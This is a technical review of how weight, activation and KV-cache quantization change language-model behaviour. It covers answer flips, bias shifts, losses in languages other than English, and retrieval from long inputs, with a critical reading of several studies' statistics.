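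Flips ignore any change that leaves the top answer in place, so Dutta and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the two models' output distributions differ:

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability the original model gives to option or token x, Q(x) is the probability the quantized model gives it, and the sum runs over all x. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a change on one token can't cancel a change on another, as it can in perplexity. For the four options above, whose correct answer kept its place, the result is 0.19 nats. On MMLU, KL divergence and the share of flips had a rank correlation of 0.98 across models and methods, so counting flips, which takes less computation, is a good substitute there.

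### Whether flips matter when accuracy holds

Dutta and colleagues argue that people who quantize a model want it to behave like the original, so evaluations should measure how similar the two are. They also argue that a multiple-choice score, which often depends on a single token, is a poor guide to the long answers people usually want. They tested this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 marking the replies out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 at 16 bits and between 6.80 and 7.02 with the three 4-bit methods. Scores fell more on the second turn, which asks for a follow-up to the first reply. With GPTQ at 4 bits, the second-turn score fell from 7.35 to 6.39, while the first-turn score fell from 7.50 to 7.21.

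The MT-Bench evidence is weaker than the MMLU results. GPTQ with 8-bit weights flipped only 0.3 percent of the same model's MMLU answers, yet its MT-Bench score also dropped, to 7.23. Part of the drop at 4 bits may therefore be noise in the scoring. Some quantized versions of the 13-billion-parameter model scored higher than the original. Dutta and colleagues also read the replies themselves and found a clear decline. For instance, when asked to begin every sentence with the letter A, the 4-bit model produced a list of sentences with the second word capitalised. They acknowledge that this reading was subjective and that flips are "only a warning" that may or may not lead to visible harm.

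A better reason to care about flips is that they can go mostly in one direction on some kinds of question while balancing out overall. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 quantized versions of ten chat models on 13 datasets about social bias. On one dataset, 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased, even though the overall bias score did not change significantly.

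The 21 percent is probably too high. It comes from free-text conversations that another model, LLaMA Guard 3, labeled as safe or unsafe. When a human checked its labels on three similar datasets, only 64 percent of the changes they showed were real. Two multiple-choice datasets, which needed no such labeling, had flip rates of 13 to 14 percent.

The results for particular groups are more worrying. The BBQ dataset asks questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, and the correct response is to say so. After simple rounding of its weights to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-0.5B changed 39 percent of its answers to the 732 questions about men. About 211 answers became biased and 75 became unbiased, a much larger difference than chance would produce. Across all models and methods, the changes were nearly even, with 8.9 percent of answers becoming biased and 7.2 percent becoming unbiased.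 Hua and colleagues report the groups with the most lopsided changes, so this example is extreme, but an average would have hidden it.

### Agreement between the original and quantized model

Two models that are usually right will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the opening example, both versions were right on 675 questions and both were wrong on 240, so they agreed 91.5 percent of the time. Two unrelated models with the same scores would agree about 59.5 percent of the time, which gives κ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance.

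In *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), Rababah, Qamar and colleagues used llama.cpp to quantize four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to between 8 and 2 bits, then calculated kappa between the quantized models and the originals. From 8 down to 4 bits, kappa was 0.53 to 0.76 on ARC, a science test, and 0.64 to 0.88 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They conclude that no quantized model behaves identically to its original.

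But much of the disagreement probably comes from how they ran the originals. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.1 percent on ARC at full precision to 64.2 percent at 8 bits, then scored 64.5 at 4 bits. Its perplexity rose from 6.45 to 8.12 and then 8.35. Eight-bit rounding rarely does this much damage, and if it did, rounding to 4 bits would probably add much more. A difference in prompts or software between the original and quantized runs is a more likely cause. Vicuna-7B, another of the four, even gained ten points on ARC at 8 bits.

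Rababah and colleagues also report too high a headline flip rate. They take the best case, in which both versions of Mistral-7B were right on 68.2 percent of ARC questions, and infer that the other 31.8 percent flipped. That remainder includes the questions both versions got wrong, and the real flip rate, calculated from their accuracy figures, was about 15 percent. On Winogrande, which has two options per question, kappa never exceeded 0.17, but the original models scored only 52 to 57 percent there, close to guessing, so the low agreement reveals little about quantization.

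### Whether flips are only noise

Flips may be harmless. If a model gave two answers nearly equal probability, rounding tips it one way or the other, and on average the user loses nothing. A good deal of evidence supports this. Hua and colleagues found that high-uncertainty responses flipped 10 to 20 percent of the time in most datasets, while confident ones rarely changed. They also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to be less certain of its answers, and rounding then flipped more of them.

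Models can also change their answers without any quantization. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format that keeps more digits but covers a smaller range. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of 100 school mathematics problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but it solved nine problems only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. The two versions wrote different text whenever the top two tokens were almost equally likely at some step, because one changed token alters everything that follows. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the top two tokens were exactly tied in half of the cases where the outputs diverged.

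Quantizing a model to 8 bits may change no more of its answers than switching the software that runs it. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which introduces models that choose among fixed options, compares 8-bit and 16-bit versions on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points, although 948 to 1,240 answers changed in each direction, from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In a check of the largest model on 1,200 decisions, changing only the precision altered 0.8 percent of the choices, and so did changing only the software.

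Random changes can still do harm. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B in the simplest way and tested it on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 6-bit version gave a different answer from the 8-bit version on 15.8 percent of the questions (counting changes from one wrong option to another), but its accuracy was about the same, at 49.8 percent against 49.5 for the 8-bit version. That fits the view that such changes are harmless. The 4-bit version changed 50.6 percent of the answers, and random noise of the same overall size in the weights changed 52.1 percent on average, so by that measure the rounding error was no different from noise. But accuracy fell to 36.8 percent with rounding and 38.4 percent with noise, so the model lost much of its ability in both cases.

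For the precision discount, the net loss matters more than the number of flips. A network that loses 40 correct answers and gains 40 others has about as much ability as before, at least on that test, so balanced flips are no reason to think it needed more bits.

### Telling noise from loss

The obvious check is the ratio of losses to gains, which requires only the paired answers. A ratio near one means that rounding has not lowered the score on that test. In the closed-book tests, losses outnumbered gains by about three to one, but random noise alone can push the ratio above one on open questions. It is fairer to compare the ratio with the one that random noise of the same size produces in the same model.

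Repeated runs of the unquantized model give a baseline for how many flips to expect without rounding. The runs have to differ in some way, such as the numerical format, the software or the order of the options. Du and colleagues found that repeating a run in the same format on the same machine gave identical output, which would make the baseline look like zero. The baseline varies widely between set-ups. On the mathematics problems, it was 19 percent for Qwen2.5-3B and 2 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 66 percent.

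This casts doubt on some of the highest flip rates that Dutta and colleagues report. Cohere's Command R+ solved 69.5 percent of problems from the same mathematics set at both 16 and 8 bits, but 12.4 percent of its answers flipped. Without a second full-precision run, we can't tell how many of those flips quantization caused. The doubt is smaller on MMLU, where GPTQ with 8-bit weights flipped at most 1.4 percent of answers, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the 4 to 9 percent at 4 bits.

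Harder items can reveal a loss that easy ones don't, because a model that favors the right answer by a wide margin can lose much of that margin before its answer changes. In the 4-bit bitsandbytes format, Llama 2 70B flipped 4.7 percent of its answers on TriviaQA (16-bit score 75 percent) and 5.7 percent on MMLU (16-bit score 63 percent). Difficulty isn't the only factor, since the model lost 1.7 correct answers for each one it gained on TriviaQA, where it had to produce the answer itself, and only 1.3 on MMLU.

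Testing only hard questions can exaggerate the loss from quantization. If researchers keep the questions that the original model got right once, they include some that it guessed, and it would miss some of those on a second try even without rounding. Researchers can remove most of this luck by keeping only the hard questions that the original answers correctly in several varied runs. If the quantized model then misses more of them than another full-precision run does, the difference is a real loss.

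## Languages other than English

Most tests of quantized models are in English, so they cannot show a loss in any other language. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, compared many languages and asked people to judge the results. After they rounded the weights of a 103-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, its automatic scores in Japanese fell by 1.7 percent on average, but human raters reported a drop of 16.0 percent on realistic prompts. The two percentages are on different scales, which exaggerates the gap, but the ratings point to a loss that the automatic tests missed.

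### Why other languages may be more exposed

A model has seen far less text in most languages than in English. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, note that only 0.03 percent of Llama 2's training text was in Norwegian. As with rare facts, what the model learned from so few examples may have little redundancy in the weights, so a small rounding error could spoil it.

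The rounding itself may also favour English. GPTQ and AWQ decide how to round by running a sample of text, called calibration text and usually in English, through the model. GPTQ corrects its rounding errors on this sample, so the errors can be larger on text that differs from it.

Common tests can hide the damage to low-bit models in other languages, because many are machine translations of English multiple-choice questions. Marchisio and colleagues translated MMLU into nine languages with Google Translate but kept the answer letters in English, so the model never had to write Japanese or Arabic. Translation also makes some questions ambiguous. Borgersen and Goodwin give the example of "When was the last time ku won the championship?", which refers to a Kansas basketball team. Llama 3.3 70B could answer it in English but not in Norwegian, where the language is no longer a clue that the team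 is American.

### Automatic scores and human ratings

Marchisio and colleagues tested four Cohere models: Command R+ (103 billion parameters), Command R (35 billion), and two Aya 23 models (35 and 8 billion). The tests covered up to 23 languages. The automatic tests included the translated MMLU, school mathematics problems, translation to and from English, and a check that the model replied in the language the user wanted.

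The human ratings covered only the largest model and five languages. Raters with native-level command of each language saw two replies to the same prompt, one from the original model and one from the quantized model, in random order, and chose the better one. Each language had 150 difficult prompts and 150 easier ones. GPT-4 judged the same pairs in the four languages other than English. The table shows the results for 4-bit weights. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the quantized model's reply, so two equally good models would each score 50 percent.

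| Language | Change in automatic scores | Human win rate, difficult prompts | GPT-4 win rate, difficult prompts | Human win rate, easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.3% | 41.7% | 44.8% | 45.3% |
| Spanish | −0.5% | 47.7% | 41.7% | 49.3% |
| Japanese | −1.7% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 51.3% |
| Korean | −0.6% | 47.7% | 47.1% | 46.0% |
| English | −2.0% | 46.3% | not tested | 45.0% |

The 16.0 percent drop in Japanese is the gap between the quantized model's 42.0 percent win rate and an even 50 percent, divided by 50. Raters preferred the quantized model on about 63 of 150 prompts, when equal models would have won 75 each. A win rate measures how often replies were worse but not by how much, so a model whose replies were all very slightly worse could lose nearly every comparison. The human figure therefore doesn't mean that the real damage was nine times what the automatic tests showed.

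The results from human raters are also noisy. With 150 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50 percent is about 4 points, so the Japanese result is at the edge of what chance could produce. The win rate in Korean was 44.0 percent with 8-bit weights and 47.7 percent with 4-bit weights, although the 4-bit model should be worse. Averaged over the four languages other than English, the win rate on difficult prompts was 44.8 percent from 600 judgements, about 2.5 standard errors below 50. That is probably a real loss, though the evidence is a little weaker than 2.5 standard errors would normally be, because all the raters judged replies to versions of the same 150 prompts. On the easier prompts the average was 48.0 percent, which chance could explain.

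A multiple-choice test checks one letter, a mathematics test checks the final number, and a translation test counts words shared with a reference. Unlike these automatic tests, the raters could judge whether a long reply followed the instructions, stayed coherent and sounded natural. Marchisio and colleagues report which reply the raters preferred but not why, so it isn't clear which of these qualities affected their choices.

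Reading whole replies to hard prompts seems to reveal the loss even when a program does the reading, so the kind of task may matter more than having a human judge. GPT-4 judged the same replies and gave the quantized model an average win rate of 44 percent on the difficult prompts, close to the human figure. Its figure nearly matched the raters' on Japanese but differed by 6 points on Spanish.

People noticed no more loss in the other four languages than in English. Averaged over the two sets of prompts, the quantized model's win rate was 45.7 percent in English and 46.4 percent in the other languages. The ratings are therefore evidence that automatic tests miss damage, but not that they miss more of it outside English.

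Marchisio and colleagues also collected ratings for a version with 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations, which matters more for the precision discount because its multiplications are 8-bit. They used SmoothQuant, a method that shifts some of the difficulty of rounding outliers from the activations to the weights. This version's average win rate outside English was 48.2 percent on difficult prompts and 47.6 percent on easier ones, which may be a slight loss but is small enough to be chance.

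### Mathematics, scripts and the amount of training text

Mathematics scores fell the most on the automatic tests. With 4-bit weights, Command R's accuracy on school problems fell from 49.8 to 43.3 percent in languages other than English, and from 44.4 to 36.7 percent in Chinese. In English it fell only from 58.5 to 57.2 percent. The larger Command R+ lost much less, falling from 70.6 to 68.6 percent outside English. Some relative losses look worse than they are because the model's score was already low. For example, the smallest Aya model lost 44 percent of its Japanese score, a fall from 12.8 to 7.2 percent.

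Scores on the automatic tests also fell more in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. When Command R+'s weights were rounded to 4 bits with one step size per column, its scores fell by an average of 1.9 percent in these languages and 0.7 percent in Latin-script languages. With a separate step size for each group of 128 weights, the losses were 0.7 and 0.4 percent. The human ratings showed no such gap.

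The effect of script is hard to separate from that of the amount of training text. Cohere has not published its training mixture, so Marchisio and colleagues used each language's share of mC4, a public collection of web text, as a stand-in. Across nine languages, that share accounted for 24 percent of the variation in losses with 8-bit weights and 63 percent with the coarser 4-bit rounding. Japanese lost somewhat more than Portuguese although mC4 has slightly more Japanese text, so script, or distance from English more generally, may also play a part.

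Translation tests on more languages suggest that training text matters more than script. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) tested five models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on translation between English and 55 languages and dialects, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure. The table shows scores for translation from English at 16 bits, about 4 bits and the lowest GGUF level, which they call 2-bit.

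| Model | French | Japanese | Bengali | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8 / 80.6 / 79.2 | 85.7 / 85.6 / 83.7 | 76.1 / 75.2 / 59.9 | 42.0 / 40.6 / 37.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 / 80.9 / 79.8 | 85.6 / 85.4 / 84.2 | 80.9 / 80.5 / 78.9 | 67.5 / 67.1 / 58.7 |

Japanese lost hardly more than French, despite its non-Latin script. Zulu, which uses the Latin alphabet but has little text online, lost the most in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marie and Fujita warn that COMET scores aren't on a common scale across languages and can be high for text that isn't a translation, so only the large differences are informative. In a study of retrieval from long documents in 26 languages, script also had no consistent effect.

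Small models at 3 bits had far larger losses. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, rounded the weights of two 3-billion-parameter models with GPTQ and English calibration text. In Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.35 in English, 3.04 in Japanese and 4.37 in Arabic. Yet accuracy on Global MMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice test, fell about as much in English (22.9 points, from 64.7 to 41.8 percent) as in Japanese (21.4 points, from 52.1 to 30.7 percent).

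The similar falls in accuracy make unequal losses look equal. Guessing among four options scores 25 percent, so a language that starts with a lower score can lose fewer points before reaching that level. The rounded model kept 42 percent of its lead over guessing in English, 21 percent in Japanese and 12 percent in Korean, where it scored 28.1 percent.

English scores aren't always the most stable under quantization. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) compares score changes under five quantization methods. English scores varied less than those in other languages on a multilingual version of the BBQ bias test and on questions involving harmful instructions. But on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, English scores varied more than French scores.

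### Changing the calibration language

If English calibration text caused the losses, calibrating in other languages should reduce them. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett tested this in *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), at 4 bits on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With GPTQ on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity in Hausa was 11.0 at full precision, 19.0 after calibration in English and 14.3 after calibration with text from ten languages. The mixture also slightly lowered English perplexity, from 8.30 to 8.18. Calibrating with Swahili text alone gave worse results, even in Swahili.

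AWQ was much less sensitive to the calibration language. Chimoto and colleagues found that it picked out the same channels whichever language they used. Its average perplexity ranged from 14.5 to 15.0 across the calibration texts. The full-precision model's was 15.8, but rounding rarely improves a model that much, so the baseline probably ran under different conditions. The comparison between calibration texts is more reliable than the comparison with full precision.

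These gains in perplexity have not yet led to clear gains in ability. With GPTQ, the best mixture raised average accuracy on Global MMLU from 48.9 to 50.5 percent, with an error of about 1.1 points on each figure. Thomas instead trained a small correction for each language after rounding. In languages other than English, the corrections undid 64 to 69 percent of the rise in perplexity, depending on the model, but recovered only 17 to 28 percent of the lost accuracy.

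Calibration language matters more at very low bit widths. Marie and Fujita calibrated Llama 3.1 8B on English or Bengali text. For translation from English to Bengali, the choice made no difference at 4 bits. At the lowest bit width, the model scored 48.0 with Bengali calibration and 44.9 with English, both far below the original model's 75.6. The results for translation from Bengali to English are unclear, because the paper's text reports a gain of 0.8 points but its published scores show a loss of 0.8 points.

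Calibrating on English text can't fully explain the larger losses in other languages. Marchisio and colleagues rounded the Aya models with the bitsandbytes library, which uses no calibration text. On the tests available in both English and other languages, the 35-billion-parameter model at 4 bits still lost 5.3 percent of its score in the other languages, compared with 2.5 percent in English.

### A large model that lost little in Norwegian

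Borgersen and Goodwin, however, concluded that quantization with English calibration text does not disproportionately harm other languages. They quantized Llama 3.3 70B to GGUF files at the 4-, 3- and 2-bit levels, calibrating each on English, Norwegian or Malayalam text. They then tested the files on MixEval, a mixture of existing benchmarks, in English and in a Norwegian translation. Scores fell only slightly at each step down, and calibrating in Norwegian gave no significant benefit.

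Their statistics support only part of that conclusion. The significance tests compare the calibration languages with one another, and none compares the loss in Norwegian with the loss in English. In the multiple-choice part, the model also had to give a valid option as its first token, which Borgersen and Goodwin acknowledge could favour the weaker versions by preventing failures to follow the prompt.

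Norwegian is also an easy case because it is closely related to English, and a 70-billion-parameter model has more redundancy than a small one. In Marie and Fujita's results for the same model, the 4-bit GGUF version lost at most half a point in any of the six languages they report for translation from English, but the lowest-precision version lost 8.8 points in Zulu. Borgersen and Goodwin's result may therefore not extend to languages that the model handles less well.

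They also had no human raters, and they say native speakers might still prefer the versions calibrated in their own language. Newer studies have covered more languages and tasks, including tool use in Polish, but nobody appears to have repeated Marchisio and colleagues' human comparison on newer models. Marie and Fujita list controlled human evaluation as future work.

The best-supported finding is that small models rounded to 2 or 3 bits lose more in languages with little training text. Several groups found this with different models and methods. For large models at 4 bits, the extra loss outside English is usually small on automatic tests. People may notice much more damage than those tests show, but the evidence is a few hundred comparisons with a single 2024 model. That is enough to justify more human evaluations but not to reliably estimate how much damage the tests miss.

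## Long inputs

Many language models accept inputs of 128,000 tokens, enough for a novel, but most tests of quantized models use a small fraction of that. Mekala and colleagues found that on English retrieval tasks, models with 4-bit weights did about as well as the originals with 8,000-token inputs but much worse with 128,000-token inputs. At the longer length, the worst of three 4-bit methods lowered scores by an average of 23 percentage points.

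### How a model finds something in a long text

As a model reads, each layer computes a key and a value for every token, both of them lists of numbers. The key works like an index entry, and the value holds the content. To predict the next token, the layer computes a query, compares it with every stored key, and gives each comparison a score. The scores become weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(score of i) / Σ exp(score of j)

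where the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The layer then mixes the values in proportion to these weights, a step called attention.

Suppose that the key of the right token scores 12 points higher than all the others, which are tied. It gets 95 percent of the attention weight in a text of 8,000 tokens, but only 56 percent in one of 128,000 tokens, because there are sixteen times as many other keys. If rounding errors cut its lead from 12 to 11, its weight falls by 7 percentage points in the short text, to 88 percent, and by 24 in the long one, to 32 percent.

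These figures only illustrate the principle, because real models have many layers and their competing keys are not tied. The arithmetic is sound, but the idea that it explains the losses in long texts is still a conjecture, because none of the experiments below measured attention scores during a long search.

Mekala and colleagues suggest a different cause, which they did not test. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that grows with the position. Rounding errors in these rotations, they write, could "possibly" build up over a long input. BF16 is coarse enough to make this plausible. Between 65,536 and 131,072 it can represent only every 512th whole number, so software that stored positions in BF16 would give many neighbouring tokens the same position. Software can avoid this by calculating the angles in 32 bits. But the BF16 baseline would have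 the same errors, so they can't explain on their own why a 4-bit model does worse than the baseline.

### Rounding the stored keys and values

The model stores all these keys and values in the KV cache, which grows with every token. For long texts the cache can take more memory than the weights, so engineers often round it too. In a W4A16 model the cache usually holds 16-bit numbers, but they are already slightly wrong because the model computed them with rounded weights, and rounding the cache adds a second error.

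The effect of cache rounding on long texts has been known since at least 2024, when Li, Ning and colleagues, in *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models*, rounded weights, activations and the KV cache separately in models that accept 16K or 32K tokens. In one test, the model read hundreds of lines, each pairing a name with a number, and had to give the number on one line. Each model answered 500 questions at each of six text lengths from 4K to 16K tokens.

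Rounding the weights or the cache caused larger losses in texts of 4K tokens or more than in shorter ones. At the same bit width, most models lost more from rounding the cache than from rounding the weights. To keep the loss within 2 percent, Li and colleagues recommended a 4-bit cache below 4K tokens and an 8-bit cache at 4K or more. They thought 4-bit weights were acceptable for both shorter and longer texts.

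Model families differed a great deal in how much accuracy they lost. LongChat, built on the first Llama models, lost accuracy beyond 6K tokens even with an 8-bit cache. Vicuna, built on Llama 2, lost almost none with an 8-bit cache but did lose accuracy with a 4-bit one. The Mistral models lost no significant accuracy with a 4-bit cache, but they answered nearly every question correctly even without compression, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a loss.

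Li and colleagues also examined attention directly, but only on short ethical questions. With a 3-bit cache, one layer of Llama 2 7B attended less to the question than it did before rounding. So cache rounding can disturb attention, but this result doesn't show that the disturbance causes the failures in long texts.

### Retrieval at 8K, 64K and 128K tokens

Mekala and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 at 7, 32 and 72 billion. They compared each BF16 original with five quantized versions: FP8, GPTQ at 8 bits, and AWQ, GPTQ and BNB-nf4 at 4 bits. They ran each version on about 9,700 test items, including 8,700 retrieval questions.

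Averaged over all models and tasks, FP8 lost 0.2 points and 8-bit GPTQ lost 0.8, although the paper swaps these two figures in one place. AWQ lost 1.8 points, 4-bit GPTQ 2.7 and BNB-nf4 6.9. Most of BNB-nf4's loss comes from the two retrieval tests. All losses in the study are differences in percentage points, even where the paper has "59%".

One of these was RULER in English, where the model must find items hidden in a long text among similar decoys. Some of the items are 32-character codes, which are almost impossible to guess. The table shows the accuracy that the paper's regression implies for a typical model and task.

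| Version | 8K tokens | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 99.6% | 78% | 60% |
| FP8 | 98.4% | 77% | 55% |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 99.2% | 78% | 59% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.2% | 77% | 52% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 98.3% | 72% | 46% |
| BNB-nf4, 4-bit | 99.2% | 64% | 32% |

The regression somewhat overstates the largest losses. It estimates a 28-point loss for BNB-nf4 at 128K, while the simple average is at most 23. FP8's loss of about 5 points at 128K is just short of statistical significance, but it is still relevant because FP8 is the only version here that multiplies 8-bit activations, and estimating the precision discount requires that kind of evidence.

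Part of the growth in loss with length comes from measuring it in points. At 8K the original models found almost everything, so there was little room for a difference to show. Measured as a change in the odds of a right answer, the 4-bit GPTQ loss was larger at 8K than at 128K, though that estimate rests on very few errors. The comparison between 64K and 128K is safer because neither score is near the top or bottom of the scale. All three 4-bit methods and FP8 lowered the odds more at 128K than at 64K. Longer inputs therefore do seem to make the damage worse, though less than they appear to in raw points.

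Individual models varied more than the averages did. With BNB-nf4, Llama 3.1 8B lost 30.7 points on RULER at the two longer lengths and Qwen-2.5 7B lost 29.7. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.2 points and Qwen-2.5 72B lost 10.3.

### One model's collapse and the results by language

The other retrieval test, ONERULER, covers 26 languages. It asks the model to find an item in a text, but in half of the questions the text contains only decoys and the model has to say that the item is missing. With BNB-nf4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points over 64K and 128K tokens (an appendix gives 66), while Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6.

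Each kind of question is worth only 50 points, so to lose 59, the 70-billion-parameter Llama must have become worse both at finding items and at noticing that they were missing. Yet BNB-nf4 lowered the same model's RULER score by less than 10 points, and on ONERULER the 8-billion-parameter Llama did better with BNB-nf4 than with any other quantization method. Low precision alone probably wouldn't produce this pattern. The cause is more likely specific to this model, this method and the software that combined them, but Mekala and colleagues did not look for it.

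The collapse also distorts the results by language. Mekala and colleagues sorted the languages into English, other languages with a large Wikipedia, and four with a small one (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil). At 8 bits, no group's accuracy changed by more than 2 points. With BNB-nf4, accuracy fell by an average of 14 points in the non-English languages with a large Wikipedia and 8.4 points in those with a small one. English lost between 2.1 and 4.6 points across the three 4-bit methods. They conclude that accuracy can fall up to five times as much outside English.

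Over all 26 languages, these figures imply an average BNB-nf4 loss of nearly 13 points across the five models. Llama 3.1 70B alone lost 59 points, which accounts for almost 12 points of that average. The factor of five therefore comes mostly from Llama 3.1 70B in BNB-nf4.

The other two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, better represent the typical case. AWQ lost 4.7 points in the small languages, and GPTQ lost 3.8 in the large non-English ones. In the paper's regression over all lengths, AWQ reduced the odds of a right answer by about 16 percent in both English and the small languages, and by 7 percent in the large non-English ones. GPTQ reduced them by 14 to 18 percent in all three groups. Only the losses outside English were statistically significant, but only one in 26 questions was in English, so a loss of the same size was harder to detect there. Like the human ratings that Marchisio and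 colleagues collected, these results show little extra damage outside English at 4 bits.

### Questions about whole books

NoCha, the third test with long inputs, uses books of up to 128K tokens. For each question, the model reads a book and judges two nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false, and it gets credit only if it judges both correctly. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5), and the BF16 models averaged about 30 percent.

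None of the quantized versions scored significantly differently from the originals, but a significant difference was hardly possible. Even if quantization had completely destroyed the ability to reason about a book, the average score would have fallen by only about 5 points. The test was too hard for the original models, which created a floor effect, so the similar scores are no evidence that quantization is harmless.

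A model can score below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and one that always answered "false" would score zero. All the models leaned toward "false", and AWQ strengthened this tendency on average. That may be why a few versions lost 12 to 14 points on books above 75K tokens, including the AWQ and 4-bit GPTQ versions of Qwen-2.5 72B. Mekala and colleagues warn against reading much into changes so close to chance.

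### Biographies and stories

Two further tasks required long answers, typically 250 to 650 tokens, to short prompts. In the first, the models wrote biographies of 100 people, and a program checked the claims against search results. FP8 gained 0.8 points and 8-bit GPTQ lost 0.1. The 4-bit methods lost 1.3 (AWQ), 1.9 (GPTQ) and 2.1 points (BNB-nf4), and only the BNB-nf4 loss was statistically significant.

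Most of the decline came from models giving no checkable information. Llama 3.1 70B did this in 52 percent of its biographies with BNB-nf4 and 29 percent at BF16. A user would see a refusal or an empty answer, which does less harm than a false one.

Mekala and colleagues also grouped the people by how often Wikipedia mentions them. Scores fell most, by up to 3.7 points, for the most frequently mentioned people. Scores for obscure people were already low and had little room to fall, so this does not show that facts about famous people are the most fragile, and it does not necessarily contradict the finding that rounding removes rare facts first. Relative losses follow a different order. The paper's regression on the logarithm of the score implies that BNB-nf4 lowered scores by roughly 35 percent for people of medium frequency, 17 percent for the rarest and 7 percent for the best known. Only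 the first figure is statistically significant. The percentages are rough because empty answers score zero, which has no logarithm, so the calculation must have adjusted for them in some way.

The other writing task was a short story that had to meet 9, 23 or 39 requirements. AWQ and 4-bit GPTQ met slightly more of them than the originals, while BNB-nf4 lost 1.0 point and FP8 lost 1.8, the largest drop. Both losses were statistically significant. Mekala and colleagues call the FP8 result unexpected, given how well that format did elsewhere. GPT-4o's ratings of the stories' coherence fell by about 10 points for quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B (excluding FP8) and by 6.8 for Qwen-2.5 7B, but rose by 0.7 for Qwen-2.5 72B.

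### Red Hat's opposite conclusion

Engineers at Red Hat ran nearly 200,000 tests on RULER and concluded that quantized models match the originals on long inputs. One of them, Kurtić, had earlier found little loss in Llama 3.1 on short benchmarks. Red Hat sells software for running AI models, and its article promotes its own quantized models and compression tool. The article is dated February 2024, before Llama 3.1 was released, so it must have appeared later.

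Averaged over formats and lengths, the quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B kept 99.2 percent of the original's score, and those of the 70-billion-parameter model kept 98.6 percent. The one exception was at 128K tokens, where the 4-bit versions kept only 85 and 88 percent.

That drop barely shows in the headline average, which covers 18 combinations of three formats and six lengths. A 15 percent loss in one combination lowers the average by 0.8 points. If the other 17 had scored 100 percent, the average would have been 99.2 percent, the figure reported for the smaller model.

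| | Red Hat | Mekala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | The same, plus three Qwen-2.5 models |
| 4-bit methods | One (GPTQ) | AWQ, GPTQ and BNB-nf4 |
| RULER tasks | Retrieval, tracing links, aggregation and question answering | Three kinds of retrieval |
| Input lengths | Six, from 4K to 128K | 8K, 64K and 128K |
| Main result | Share of the original's score, averaged over formats and lengths | Points lost by each method, mostly at 64K and 128K |

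Red Hat's engineers dismiss the 128K result as noise because the original models scored below 65 at that length, too low to be useful by RULER's standard, and a ratio of two low scores can vary widely. They are right that the original models struggle with inputs that long. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answering questions about documents lost a median of 10.4 points between 32K and 128K tokens, and Llama 3.1 70B lost 27.7.

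The drop is still probably not noise, though few people would use either version at that length. Nearly 200,000 tests spread over two models, four versions of each and six lengths come to about 4,000 per combination. If the original scored 60, the standard error on each score would be under 1 point, while a 15 percent loss would be 9 points. A score of 60 would also be far above what a model could get by guessing.

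The two groups agree that 8-bit versions hold up well and that 4-bit versions get worse at 128K, but they disagree about shorter lengths. Red Hat found almost no loss up to 64K, while Mekala and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ lost accuracy at 64K. Different builds can't be the reason, because Mekala and colleagues used the same 4-bit GPTQ files for Llama 3.1 as Kurtić's team. The most likely reason is the choice of tasks. Retrieval among many decoys depends on exact matches between queries and keys, and Red Hat mixed it with other tasks, which would reduce the measured loss. Nobody seems to have checked this by scoring the same files on both sets of tasks.

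### Newer tests and longer inputs

Work published in 2026 has concentrated on the KV cache. *D-Quant* (2026) introduces a method that stores it at about 2.26 bits per value, with shorter codes for common values. Averaged over RULER input lengths from 4K to 128K tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 86.5 with this cache, compared with 87.3 at BF16, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.9, compared with 89.7.

At 128K alone, the new method scored 70.9 on Qwen3-8B and 74.7 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 57.1 and 66.2 for the best competing low-bit method. The new method's developers ran the comparison and had reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Even so, it shows that a cache of just over 2 bits can preserve most retrieval from long texts, which is surprising given Li and colleagues' advice to use 8 bits from 4K tokens upwards. The same low-bit methods differed much less on LongBench-E, another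 test with long inputs, so a developer who used only that test might have thought them nearly equivalent.

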